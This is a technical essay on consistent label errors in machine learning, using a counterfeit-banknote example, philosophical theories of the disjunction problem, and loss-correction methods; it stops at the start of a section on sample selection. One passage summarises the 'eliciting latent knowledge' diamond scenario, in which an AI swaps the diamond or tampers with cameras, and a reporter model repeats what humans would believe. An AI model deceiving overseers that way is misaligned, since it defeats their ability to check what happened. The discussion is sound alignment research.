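# Systematic label errors and the disjunction problem in machine learning

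## What consistent mislabelling is and why it differs from noise

Consistent mislabelling happens when the people who label training data make the same mistake every time they meet a certain kind of item. For example, cashiers who cannot tell good counterfeits from genuine banknotes will label all such counterfeits as genuine. A system trained on their labels may then learn the cashiers' category, which includes good counterfeits, instead of the bank's, which does not. Random errors do much less damage of this kind, but most research on bad labels has studied errors that behave like random ones.

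In supervised learning, a labeller (a person or another model) assigns a class to each item in a training set, and an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those assignments. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard form, in which each candidate rule incurs a penalty, or loss, wherever its output differs from the label, and training looks for the rule with the lowest average loss. The designers want the rule to draw a particular distinction, the intended concept, but that concept affects the loss only through the labels. Song and colleagues cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

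### Kinds of label error

Researchers classify label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. Under symmetric noise, every item has the same chance of getting a wrong label, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends only on the item's true class. In an example from Song and colleagues, a dog is more likely to be labelled a cat than a fish, but all dogs are equally likely to be labelled cats. Under input-dependent noise (mostly called "instance-dependent" in the literature), the chance also depends on the features of the individual item. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with specks until it looks like an 8, which creates a risk of mislabelling that a clean 5 does not have.

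A transition matrix records these probabilities. The entry in row i, column j is the probability that an item whose true class is i receives label j. Under class-conditional noise, one matrix covers the whole dataset. Under input-dependent noise, every item can have its own matrix, which is much harder to model. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still describes the class-conditional assumption as standard, and adds that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from item to item.

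The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class for each input. There is one Bayes classifier for the true classes and another for the labels, and a flexible learner with plenty of data will approach the one for the labels because it sees only labels. This is often harmless. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise* that under symmetric noise a learner can ignore the errors and still arrive at the right rule, a property known as immunity. This requires that the right label remain the most likely one despite the noise. In other settings the two classifiers differ on some inputs, and consistent errors do their harm in this region of disagreement.

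### The banknote example

Suppose a bank wants a classifier that separates genuine banknotes from counterfeits. Of every 100 notes in its training set, 60 are genuine, 30 are crude fakes and 10 are convincing fakes. The labellers judge by eye. They label every crude fake "fake" and all the genuine notes and convincing fakes "real", so 70 notes are labelled "real" and 30 are labelled "fake".

The intended concept, "genuine", differs from these labels on the 10 convincing fakes, while the disjunctive concept, "genuine or convincingly faked", matches every label. A training procedure that minimises mistakes on the labels will therefore favour the disjunctive concept when it is working correctly.

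The same error rate can come from random mistakes. If tired labellers let 25% of the fakes through at random, whatever their quality, an average of 10 fakes in 40 are still labelled "real", but most of those are now crude ones.

| Kind of note | Number | Labelled "real", consistent errors | Labelled "real", random errors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Crude fake | 30 | 0 | 7.5 |
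| Convincing fake | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| All notes | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistakes of the intended concept | | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes of the disjunctive concept | | 0 | 15 |

With random errors, the disjunctive concept fits the labels less well than the intended one does. It does not match them on the 7.5 crude fakes that the labellers passed or the 7.5 convincing fakes that they caught.

Both patterns have the same transition matrix. A genuine note gets the label "real" with probability 1, and a fake gets it with probability 0.25. The matrix meets the usual condition for methods that rely on one, since each label is more likely on notes of its own class than on notes of the other. But 0.25 is an average over all fakes, and the patterns differ in how the probability varies from fake to fake. With random errors, it is 0.25 for every fake, so the most likely label for any fake is "fake" and the two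 Bayes classifiers agree. With consistent errors, it is 0 for a crude fake and 1 for a convincing one, so the classifiers disagree on the convincing fakes, which make up a tenth of all notes. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method working from the labels alone can guarantee good results in such a region of disagreement without further assumptions.

Class-conditional noise can do harm too, by changing which label is most likely. If a smudged note has a 60% chance of being fake, labellers who mistake a quarter of all fakes for genuine notes will label such notes "fake" only 45% of the time, so the most likely label becomes "genuine". Someone who knows the matrix can correct for this distortion because it follows from the matrix. But the matrix in the banknote example does not show which fakes were labelled genuine.

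Consistent errors don't have to be perfectly consistent either. If labellers pass each convincing fake with probability p, then on average the intended concept makes 10p mistakes on those ten notes and the disjunctive concept makes 10(1 − p), so the disjunctive concept fits better when p is above one half. *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016) gives some sense of where p might lie. In its experiment, 250 consumers and 261 cashiers in Germany and the Netherlands checked sets of 200 notes, each with 20 counterfeits taken from circulation. Consumers found 79% of the fakes and cashiers 88%, so the 75% in the example is slightly low but plausible. The participants also rejected 14.7% of the genuine notes that looked brand new, against 6.5% of genuine notes overall, which is an input-dependent error on a recognisable kind of item.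 A classifier fitted to these judgements would probably still accept new-looking notes, because about 85% of the labels on them are right. The detection rates are less informative, since an average of 79% could mean that every fake fooled a fifth of the people or that a fifth of the fakes fooled everybody.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from survey statistics to split each labelling error into parts that come from the item, the labeller's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Adding labellers helps with random errors but not with consistent ones. If each labeller has a random, independent 25% chance of error, a majority vote of nine gets a fake wrong only about 5% of the time, but on a convincing fake all nine choose the wrong answer. Agreement between labellers usually counts as evidence of good labels, but here it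 results from the error they share. Replacing the people with a language model may not help either. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives examples of systematic error in which a model keeps misclassifying certain topics or does worse on particular styles of writing.

Consistent errors can be detected statistically because a classifier can predict them. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2021) used this as the basis for a test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*. If errors are class-conditional, a classifier's expected error rate against the labels of fresh items cannot fall below a certain floor, because nothing about the individual item reveals which labels are wrong. For the banknotes, the floor is 1 − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75), or 10%, whereas the disjunctive concept has an error rate of 0% under consistent errors. On Clothing1M,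 a collection of a million clothing photographs, a network's error rate was about 16% and the floor was about 38%, so the errors in that dataset must depend on the images. Computing the floor requires an estimate of the transition matrix, which in this case came from a refined set of labels. With only the original labels, there is no floor for comparison, and a classifier that agrees with all of them appears successful.

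The pattern of errors can also matter more than their number when labels are used in a statistical estimate. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a drug-safety study in which an annotator reads patient records for signs of an adverse event, and the drug's true effect, as a regression coefficient, is 1.0. An annotator who flips 15% of the labels at random produces an estimate of 0.62. Two others are each right about 94% of the time. One mostly misses events among patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly misses them among patients who did not, which gives 1.43. Both systematic errors biased the estimate more than the random errors did, at less than half the error rate.

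### When the convincing fakes are missing

Removing the convincing fakes from the training set leaves 90 notes, 60 genuine and 30 crude fakes, all correctly labelled, so an audit of the labels would find nothing to fix. The intended concept and the disjunctive concept both classify these notes without error, but they still give different answers on convincing fakes. How the classifier labels a convincing fake once it is in use therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it select one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

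Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) drew this distinction in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond, and people who judge from camera footage whether the diamond is safe. The system might find plans that swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. To find out what really happened, one could train a second model on people's answers to questions about the scene. That model might learn to report what the first system's own predictions imply about the diamond, or what a person would conclude from the footage. The two behaviours have identical loss if people's training answers are all correct, but if any are wrong, the second fits better because it copies the mistakes.

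Opinions differ on which case is more serious. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, stressed the errors. In his example, someone presses a button on seeing a strawberry, but the training cases include a few deceptively strawberry-shaped objects, so the rule that best fits the button presses describes what makes a person believe something is a strawberry. The disjunctive concept for banknotes can be described just as naturally, as "looks genuine to the labellers". Christiano and colleagues thought that careful data collection could probably keep such errors rare enough, and that the tie was more likely to be the fundamental obstacle because it remains even when the labels are perfect.

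Dataset size matters only when convincing fakes are present. The disjunctive concept then makes 10 fewer mistakes than the intended one on 100 notes and 1,000 fewer on 10,000, so enough data will override any fixed preference the learner has for the intended concept. Without convincing fakes, the two concepts tie at any size, and the slightest preference determines which one the learner picks. The distinction is less clear when convincing fakes are present but very rare. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the honest behaviour, then training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

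Actual currency is close to the absent case, and the example uses 40 fakes per 100 notes to keep the arithmetic easy. The European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives 14 detected counterfeits per million genuine notes, most of them easy to spot. A random sample of a thousand notes would almost certainly contain no detected counterfeits. A bank would have to add fakes to its training set deliberately, and if it used ones that shopkeepers had caught by eye, it would tend to collect the crude fakes and miss the kind on which the two concepts differ.

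Philosophers of mind encountered the same ambiguity in the 1980s and called it the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs cause a certain mental symbol, and so does the occasional fox in poor light. The problem is to explain why the symbol means "dog", which makes applying it to the fox a mistake, rather than "dog or fox", which would make it correct in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no commonly agreed answer. In the banknote example, the labels favour the wrong concept in one case and neither concept in the other, so a classifier needs something besides the labels to learn "genuine".

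## The disjunction problem in philosophy and how far it matches training labels

Philosophers came to the disjunction problem while trying to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of firing neurons, can be about something else. Causal theories answer that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Jerry Fodor (1984) favoured this approach but showed that its simplest version makes error impossible.

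Fodor's argument, which he made using letters, also applies to dogs and foxes. Under a causal theory, a symbol means whatever it correlates with best. If dogs cause a symbol and a fox at night sometimes causes it too, the symbol correlates better with "dog or fox at night" than with "dog", because the wider class includes all of its causes. The symbol therefore means "dog or fox at night", which is true of the fox, so nobody has made a mistake. Any other apparent mistake can be removed in the same way, by including its cause in the symbol's meaning.

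The list can also include causes that never occurred. In an example Fodor took from Fred Dretske, another causal theorist, a planet has two watery liquids, H2O and a look-alike called XYZ, and someone there learns the concept of water from XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's concept covers both liquids, because H2O would have prompted it too. Similarly, on Dretske's view, a classifier trained on the banknote training set without convincing fakes already has the disjunctive concept if it would accept a convincing fake, even though all its training labels were right.

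Fodor noticed that the argument relies on a "principle of charity" within causal theories, by which a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best. Training a classifier follows nearly the same rule, since it looks for the concept that agrees best with the labels. The match depends on what "correlates" means. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, point out that Fodor's argument makes sense if correlation means the probability of the cause given the symbol. Widening a class can never lower that probability, so the widest class does at least as well as any other. In the banknote example with random errors, 86% of the 70 notes labelled "real" are genuine and 89% are genuine or convincingly faked, so the disjunctive concept correlates better with the label even though the errors are random.

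The usual statistical correlation coefficient also counts the notes that belong to the class but have the label "fake". The label's correlation with "genuine" is then 0.80 whether the errors are random or consistent, but its correlation with the disjunctive concept is 0.64 when they are random and 1 when they are consistent. A classifier's loss works more like this coefficient, because it penalizes the classifier for every "fake" label it contradicts. Fodor's problem in its original form therefore arises from any error, whereas a classifier with enough data has trouble mainly with consistent errors.

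Fodor ruled out the obvious answer that the symbol means "dog" because the person intends it to. An intention is itself about something, and he wanted to explain aboutness without assuming it. Philosophers who accept this restriction have looked for some other fact that separates the causes that fix a symbol's meaning from those that merely trigger the symbol.

### Five answers and what they imply for the banknotes

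Dennis Stampe's answer was that a symbol means only what causes it under normal conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, though after a drought the rings may misrepresent the tree's age. A fox seen in good light does not prompt "dog", so foxes are not part of what "dog" means. Fodor objected that the choice of normal conditions is often arbitrary. The diameter of a coin in his pocket varied with both his body temperature and the air temperature, and he saw no grounds for saying that it represented one and that the other was a background condition. The distinction seems clear for thermometers only because people make them for a purpose. Even if a symbol means "dog" in good light, it could still mean "dog or fox" in the dark.

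Good light does not help with the banknotes, because a convincing fake fools the labellers in daylight too. Defining normal conditions to include laboratory equipment would limit the label "real" to genuine notes. But those conditions are chosen because they reveal whether a note is genuine, which already assumes that "real" should mean "genuine".

Dretske proposed instead that a symbol gets its meaning during a learning period, when a teacher makes sure that only dogs prompt it. The meaning stays the same afterwards, so if a fox later prompts the symbol, the learner has made an error. Fodor doubted that learning has a definite end, but his main objection concerned how the learner would have responded to a fox during training. Suppose a whistle marks the end of training, and a minute later the learner applies the symbol to a fox. If the fox had appeared a minute before the whistle, the learner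 would have responded in the same way. The learner therefore acquired a response to dogs or foxes in training, and the later response is correct.

Fodor's doubt about when learning ends doesn't arise in machine learning, at least where engineers stop updating a network's weights before they put it into use. But his main objection then applies exactly. The network in use is the same as the network after its last update, so if it accepts a convincing fake today, it would have accepted that note at the end of training. If the training set included convincing fakes labeled "real", the objection doesn't depend on a hypothetical case, because the network learned to accept such notes during training.

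Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explained representation in terms of biological function, an approach known as teleosemantics. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive, and it keeps this function even when it fails. Suppose a rabbit has brain cells that fire when a dog appears and make the rabbit freeze. If freezing saved its ancestors from dogs, the cells have the function of registering dogs, and it is an error when they fire at a stuffed dog.

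The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection, which is that cells sensitive to anything that looks like a dog would have saved the same rabbits. Millikan and Neander reply that only real dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the cells spread. Critics answer that the cells should then mean something like "predator" rather than "dog". *Meaning and Mental Representation* (Cummins, 1989) discusses a similar difficulty that Dretske found in real organisms. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards water without oxygen, where they can survive. Southern bacteria have magnets with the opposite polarity from those of northern ones, so a southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up into water that kills it. The magnets have misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water if their function is to indicate such water, but they have worked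 perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field.

The reply about rabbits works because stuffed dogs did nothing to spread the trait. But convincing fakes labelled "real" do contribute to training, because each one pushes the network's weights towards accepting similar notes, just as a genuine note does. The function that comes from this history would be to detect notes that look genuine to the labellers. If the training set has no convincing fakes, accepting a note was rewarded only when the note was genuine, and a follower of Millikan could say that the network's function is to detect genuine notes. The look-alike objection then applies in its original form.

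In 1984 Fodor leaned towards natural functions and accepted the awkward consequence that a belief formed in normal circumstances, by a mechanism working as it should, can't be false. By 1987 he had a different theory, asymmetric dependence. Foxes prompt "dog" only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped prompting the symbol, foxes would stop too. But dogs can still prompt it after a person learns to recognise foxes. Because the dependence runs only one way, the symbol means "dog".

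The theory has trouble when nobody can tell the two causes apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once thought both were jade and could not distinguish them chemically. Anything that stopped jadeite from prompting the symbol would also have stopped nephrite, and vice versa. Because each link depends on the other, the symbol cannot mean "jadeite" or "nephrite". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it cannot even mean "jade", because the link from jade in general would hold or break together with the other two.

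Labellers who judge by eye give genuine notes and convincing fakes the same label. Counterfeiters copied the fakes from genuine notes, but that history doesn't make the fakes' link to the label depend on the genuine notes' link in Fodor's sense. His theory concerns how the links depend on each other at one moment, not how they arose. He had to exclude history because of cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell causes salivation only because food did so first, yet salivation does not mean "food".

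Another possible explanation of the asymmetry is that cashiers accept the fakes now only because they take them for genuine notes. This is true but circular, because it relies on what "genuine" means to the cashiers, which the asymmetry was supposed to explain. Cummins raises the same objection in the case of a person who mistakes shrews for mice. He adds that the result depends on how one imagines breaking a link. If shrews stop looking like mice, only the link from shrews to the symbol breaks, but if a mouse-like look stops prompting the symbol, the link from mice breaks too. With banknotes, engineers could test such changes by varying a note's appearance and its origin separately in the training data.

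The last of the five answers uses frequencies. Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, assigns each kind of thing a success rate for a given symbol. The rate is the share of times that members of the kind prompted this symbol in a person, out of all the times they prompted any symbol. The symbol refers to the kind with the highest rate. Rupert says that horses might cause only 5% of his thoughts of horses, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse makes him think of something, he thinks "horse" more than 99% of the time. A cow on a dark night may occasionally prompt "horse", but cows mostly prompt other symbols, so their rate is low.

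Every banknote in the example gets one of two labels, so the success rate of a class is the share of its notes labeled "real".

| Class of notes | Number | Success rate, consistent errors | Success rate, random errors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| All fakes | 40 | 25% | 25% |
| Crude fakes | 30 | 0% | 25% |
| Convincing fakes | 10 | 100% | 25% |
| Genuine or convincingly faked | 70 | 100% | 89% |

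With consistent errors, the result depends on which classes count as kinds. If the only kinds are genuine notes and fakes, genuine notes win by 100% to 25%, and "real" refers to them. If convincing fakes also count as a kind, they tie with genuine notes at 100%. Rupert's rule requires one kind to beat all the others, so "real" then refers to nothing. With random errors, genuine notes win whichever of these classes count as kinds.

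Rupert limited the theory to natural kinds, to symbols not built out of simpler ones, and to cases where the person has no intention that fixes the reference. Strictly, banknotes fall outside it, because they are artefacts and the labellers do intend something by "real". The calculation is still useful as an analogy, because it shows that "genuine" is selected only if something has already excluded "convincing fake" from the candidates. A learner's preference for natural classes might exclude it.

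A good list of kinds may not be enough, because a note's appearance comes between the note and its label. Philosophers call this the distality problem. A symbol might mean a distant cause, such as a dog, or a nearer one, such as the look of a dog or the image on the retina. Roche and Sober proved that theories like Rupert's always favour the nearer cause over the distant one if the nearer cause carries all of the distant one's influence on the symbol. For the banknotes, this condition holds if a note's origin affects its label only through its appearance. The proof then gives

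P("real" | genuine) − P("real") = k × [P("real" | looks genuine) − P("real")],

where k = [P(looks genuine | genuine) − P(looks genuine)] / [1 − P(looks genuine)].

If some genuine notes do not look genuine, k is less than 1, and the label "real" is more likely for notes that look genuine than for notes that are genuine. Suppose 3 of the 60 genuine notes are so worn that the labellers reject them. The probability of looking genuine is then 0.95 for genuine notes and 0.67 for notes overall, so k is about 0.85. The success rate is 95% for genuine notes and 100% for notes that look genuine.

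Roche and Sober studied seven basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some can handle the disjunction problem and others the distality problem, but none can handle both. They found one further formula that handles both, but it compares squared probabilities with no obvious reason for squaring them, and it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test.

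In the original example, "looks genuine to the labellers" was another description of the disjunctive concept. The two descriptions pick out different notes once some genuine notes are too worn to look genuine. A classifier that fits the labels exactly would then reject those notes and accept the convincing fakes.

### When the same error occurs every time

All five answers look for a core of correct uses and treat the rest as errors. The philosopher Angela Mendelovici argued in 2013 that there might be no such core, because a symbol could reliably misrepresent, meaning that it is wrong in the same way every time. Colour may be an example. Some philosophers hold that objects have no colours. If they are right, seeing something as red is always a mistake, even though it reliably follows from how surfaces reflect light.

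Mendelovici's other example is a person who represents some objects as intrinsically heavy. No object has this property, but on Earth the same sorts of things always prompt the representation. This representation also explains why the person expects such an object to be hard to lift on the Moon. Mendelovici claims only that such cases are possible and that a theory of content should not exclude them. Marc Artiga has defended teleosemantics against her examples, and she has replied.

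The labellers' position is slightly different, because they are right about genuine notes, but the same kind of explanation applies to them. A cashier who accepts a convincing fake expects the central bank to honour it, and is surprised when it does not. This makes sense if she took the note to be genuine. If she had taken it to be "genuine or convincingly faked", a refusal would not have surprised her much. That she accepts such fakes every time is therefore no reason to think she isn't making an error. We can tell that she is from what she later expects, but the training labels don't include those expectations.

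### How far the parallel holds

Philosophers and engineers both face the problem of a symbol that fits a wide class better than the narrow class it is supposed to stand for. Philosophers want to know what makes a symbol mean "dog", while engineers want to know how a network will treat the next convincing fake and how to change this if necessary. The correct theory of content would not alter the network's output for any note, and an engineer could get every output right without such a theory.

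Engineers can also appeal to intentions. The bank wants to detect genuine notes and can say so, so accepting a fake is a mistake by the bank's standard. Fodor had to explain where such a standard comes from, whereas the engineer already has one and must train the learner to follow it, and the bank's intention affects training only through the labels.

Fodor considered a repair to Dretske's theory that makes this clearer. If the learner had taken a fox for a dog before the whistle, the teacher would have corrected the response, whereas no teacher would have corrected a response to a dog. This difference could make the symbol mean "dog". Fodor rejected the repair because it relies on the teacher's intentions. An engineer has no reason to object to that, but the repair still fails for the banknotes. The teacher in Fodor's story wants the symbol to mean "dog" and can recognise a fox. With the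 banknotes, the bank has the intention but the labellers do the correcting, and they would approve the convincing fake.

Cummins describes a similar case, in which the children of a tribe learn to catch mice for a potion but practise on shrews because mice are so rare. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. Cummins argues that the symbol she has acquired still means "mouse", because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse. She also knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. A network trained on the same animals would get the practice with shrews but not this knowledge, unless engineers put something equivalent into the training data or the design of the learner.

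### The labeller's word, the label column and the internal feature

Whether the label on a convincing fake is wrong depends on what is supposed to have the meaning. The labeller uses the word "real" in its ordinary sense of "genuine". She would withdraw her judgement if she saw a laboratory report on the note showing it was fake. She has clearly made a mistake, whether or not any of the theories above is right.

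The label column in the dataset is only a list of ones and zeros. It has what philosophers call derived meaning, which comes from agreement among people, as when "%" means "percent". The designers can define the column as "genuine" or as "judged genuine by a cashier". Ten of the 100 entries are wrong under the first definition and none under the second. But redefining the column doesn't change the data or the trained network.

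The network's internal feature, a pattern of activity that is strong for some notes and weak for others, is the hardest of these to interpret. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Fodor's problem to criticise the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that the internal representations of large models are becoming more alike because the models all approximate the same underlying reality. The main evidence is that the models have similar patterns of activity. Landau and Keren object that this similarity cannot show which of several correlated things a pattern represents. For instance, two banknote classifiers trained on the same cashiers' labels could have very similar features, but both might track whether a note looks genuine rather than whether it is genuine.

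Landau and Keren suggest studying what a feature does in the rest of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise tie a feature's content to its causal role, which includes its effects as well as its causes. They note that researchers can observe and change the internal states of an artificial network much more freely than those of a brain. Studying a feature's effects should help most in networks that use the feature for many purposes. In a classifier that outputs only "real" or "fake", the feature may only raise the score for "real", which a feature for either concept would do.

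*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a LessWrong dialogue between John and Steve, applies the problem to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal states represent. Researchers often look for a feature that is active exactly when, say, a horse is present. Suppose a network has a horse feature that sometimes fires by mistake at a cow in the dark. A researcher who looked only at correlations would conclude that the feature represents horses or cows in the dark, and would miss the network's mistake. John and Steve suggest asking what training optimised the feature to do, which amounts to applying teleosemantics to networks.

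One reader replied that a concept can't be right or wrong, only the predictions someone draws from it. An observer whose horse feature fires in the dark may confidently expect to see a horse when a light comes on, and is wrong if the animal turns out to be a cow. But if the observer expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, the feature may mean "horse or cow at night".

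This test works well for the cashier, whose expectation about the central bank turns out to be false. The banknote classifier predicts only the label, and its prediction is correct for convincing fakes in the training set, so by this test it has made no mistake on them. A network that also predicted whether the central bank would honour each note could make mistakes that someone could check.

The reply does not remove the original problem, because a prediction has content too. "A horse will be visible" might mean "something that looks like a horse will be visible", and a good enough replica would confirm the second prediction but not the first. The test is most useful when the prediction is about a result that someone will measure.

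Another reader pointed out that past selection could not have acted against this response if none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. The reader proposed using future selection instead, so that a response counts as a malfunction if something will later select against it. If the central bank returns some convincing fakes and the engineers retrain their classifier, this proposal implies that the classifier had been malfunctioning. An identical classifier that nobody ever retrains would be a working detector of notes that are genuine or convincingly faked. It seems strange that a feature's meaning today would depend on whether someone retrains the network next year.

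*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) uses teleosemantics to reach a more definite conclusion. It argues that after pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the model's features represent statistics about what occurs together in text. Fine-tuning then redirects the features towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and annotations. Cojocariu (2026) takes a similar view of the models' history in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining organisms without language, which natural selection shaped through activities such as feeding and fleeing. A language model's training, in his view, selects for adequate language, and its history is connected to the world only through the human raters.

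If this is right, a feature trained on the cashiers' labels would represent what cashiers believe about a note, so it would be correct about the convincing fakes. Such a classifier could still be useful, since one that copied the cashiers perfectly would be right about 90 of the 100 notes. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have some kinds of competence about the world without representations directed at it.

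*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a different account of fine-tuning. Raters may score a model's answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training then favours answers with high scores. An answer whose meaning makes it inappropriate tends to score low for that reason. The model can therefore acquire the task of giving appropriate answers, including answers that track the truth, rather than merely probable ones.

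As long as the raters are right, the true answer is also the one they believe, so the training history supports both accounts. Where raters consistently hold a false belief, training rewards the answer they believe and penalises the true one, and it is hard to see how this could give a model the function of tracking the truth on that subject. The account based on human beliefs therefore seems better for a network trained on convincing fakes labelled "real". If the training set contains no such fakes, neither account fits better than the other, as with the two ways of answering in Christiano and colleagues' diamond example.

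## How noisy-label methods undo random errors and what they do to consistent ones

Song and colleagues compared 62 methods for training on imperfect labels. Much of the work follows one of three approaches. Loss correction uses a transition matrix to estimate what the loss would be on the true labels. Sample selection trains mainly on examples that the network fits easily. Confident learning looks for labels to which a model trained on other examples gives a low probability. In ideal conditions, each approach undoes the random errors in the banknote example, but none undoes the consistent errors, and some make matters slightly worse.

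### Loss correction

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), worked out the correction for two classes. They assumed class-conditional noise, and for the theory they also assumed that the learner knows the error rates. Call the chance that a genuine note gets the label "fake" a, and the chance that a fake gets the label "real" b. If notes with a certain appearance are genuine with probability q, then the probability r that such a note has the label "real" is

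r = (1 − a)q + b(1 − q).

Genuine notes with correct labels contribute the first term, and fakes with wrong labels contribute the second. Rearranging gives the probability that the note is genuine:

q = (r − b) / (1 − a − b).

The two rates must add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the label "real" is equally likely for both classes, so it carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

For the banknotes, a is 0 and b is 0.25, so q = (r − 0.25) / 0.75. Labellers call smudged notes "real" 55% of the time, so the correction gives (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.4. This is the true chance that a smudged note is genuine, so the classifier now correctly rejects smudged notes.

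The same formula gives very different results for the two patterns of error.

| Kind of note | Probability of the label "real" | Corrected probability of being genuine | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any fake, random errors | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Crude fake, consistent errors | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Convincing fake, consistent errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every corrected probability is right when the errors are random, but when they are consistent, the correction is wrong for every fake. It gives the 10 convincing fakes a probability of 1 of being genuine and the 30 crude ones a probability of −1/3, which is impossible. The matrix is still right on average, and so is the correction, because these 40 values average out to 0.

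Training usually applies the correction to the loss instead of to finished probabilities. Let L(real) be the loss that the network's output would incur if the label were "real", and L(fake) the loss if it were "fake". With the banknote rates, Natarajan and colleagues' method leaves the loss unchanged for notes labelled "real". For notes labelled "fake" it uses

(4/3) L(fake) − (1/3) L(real).

The negative term cancels the loss from fakes mislabeled "real". With random errors, a fake is labeled "real" a quarter of the time, so its expected loss is 0.25 L(real) + 0.75 [(4/3) L(fake) − (1/3) L(real)]. This simplifies to L(fake), the loss on the true label.

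Counting each mistake as a loss of 1 shows which concept this procedure favours.

| Concept | Actual mistakes | Corrected count, random errors (average) | Corrected count, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | 10 | 10 | −10 |

With random errors, the corrected count equals the actual number of mistakes for both concepts. With consistent errors, both concepts reject the 30 crude fakes, and each rejection counts as −1/3, for a total of −10. The intended concept also rejects the convincing fakes, which are labelled "real", and this adds 10 and brings its count to 0. The disjunctive concept accepts them and stays at −10, so it wins by 10, the same margin as without the correction. The intended concept's count is accurate because it treats all fakes alike, so only the average error rate matters. The disjunctive concept's count is wrong because it separates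 the fakes exactly as the labellers did.

Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method that weights mistakes on the two labels differently. For the banknotes, it amounts to accepting a note only if its probability of being labeled "real" is above 0.625. The smudged notes, at 0.55, fall below this threshold. But convincing fakes have a probability of 1, the same as genuine notes, so no threshold can separate the two.

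*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended loss correction to deep networks with many classes. The "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix, as in the formula above. The "forward" correction changes the network's predictions instead of the loss. The network outputs an estimate of q, the matrix converts this into a prediction of r, and training compares that prediction with the labels.

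Forward correction never produces the impossible −1/3, because the estimate of q has to lie between 0 and 1. The predicted r therefore lies between 0.25 and 1. For crude fakes the network settles on q = 0, which implies that a quarter of them should be labelled "real", but none are. Engineers who looked for this mismatch could discover that the matrix does not describe the errors properly. They could also work out how many fakes were labelled "real". If the 30 notes labelled "fake" are 75% of all fakes, there are 40 fakes in total, so 10 must be among the 70 notes labelled "real", but the calculation does not show which 10.

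The method can work very well when errors are random within each class. Patrini and colleagues took images of handwritten digits and changed 60% of the labels on certain digits to a similar digit, for example from 2 to 7. An ordinary network reached 53.0% accuracy. Forward correction reached 97.3% with the true matrix, but only 64.9% with a matrix estimated from the labels.

The estimate relies on "perfect examples", meaning items that certainly belong to their class. An ordinary network first learns to predict the labels. For each class, the method then finds the item with the highest predicted probability of that label and reads the error rates off the network's output for that item. With random errors, any fake will do, because each has a 75% chance of the label "fake", and the estimated matrix is correct. With consistent errors, the search finds a crude fake, whose chance of the label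 "fake" is 100%. The estimated matrix then contains no errors at all, so the correction changes nothing and the network learns the disjunctive concept from the labels as they stand. (Patrini and colleagues often used the 97th percentile instead of the top item. This makes no difference here, since 30 of the 100 notes are crude fakes.)

They also tried the method on Clothing1M, a photograph collection whose label errors depend on the images. Some of the photographs also had curated labels, so they could estimate the matrix by comparing the two sets of labels directly. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, and further training on 50,000 curated labels raised it to 80.4%. One dataset isn't enough to establish why the correction gained so little, but a small gain would be expected if a single matrix describes the errors badly.

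### Selecting the examples with low loss

Selection methods rely on how neural networks learn from randomly wrong labels, rather than on a transition matrix. A network first learns simple patterns that hold for most examples and only later memorises the exceptions, so a high loss early in training is a sign that the label may be wrong.

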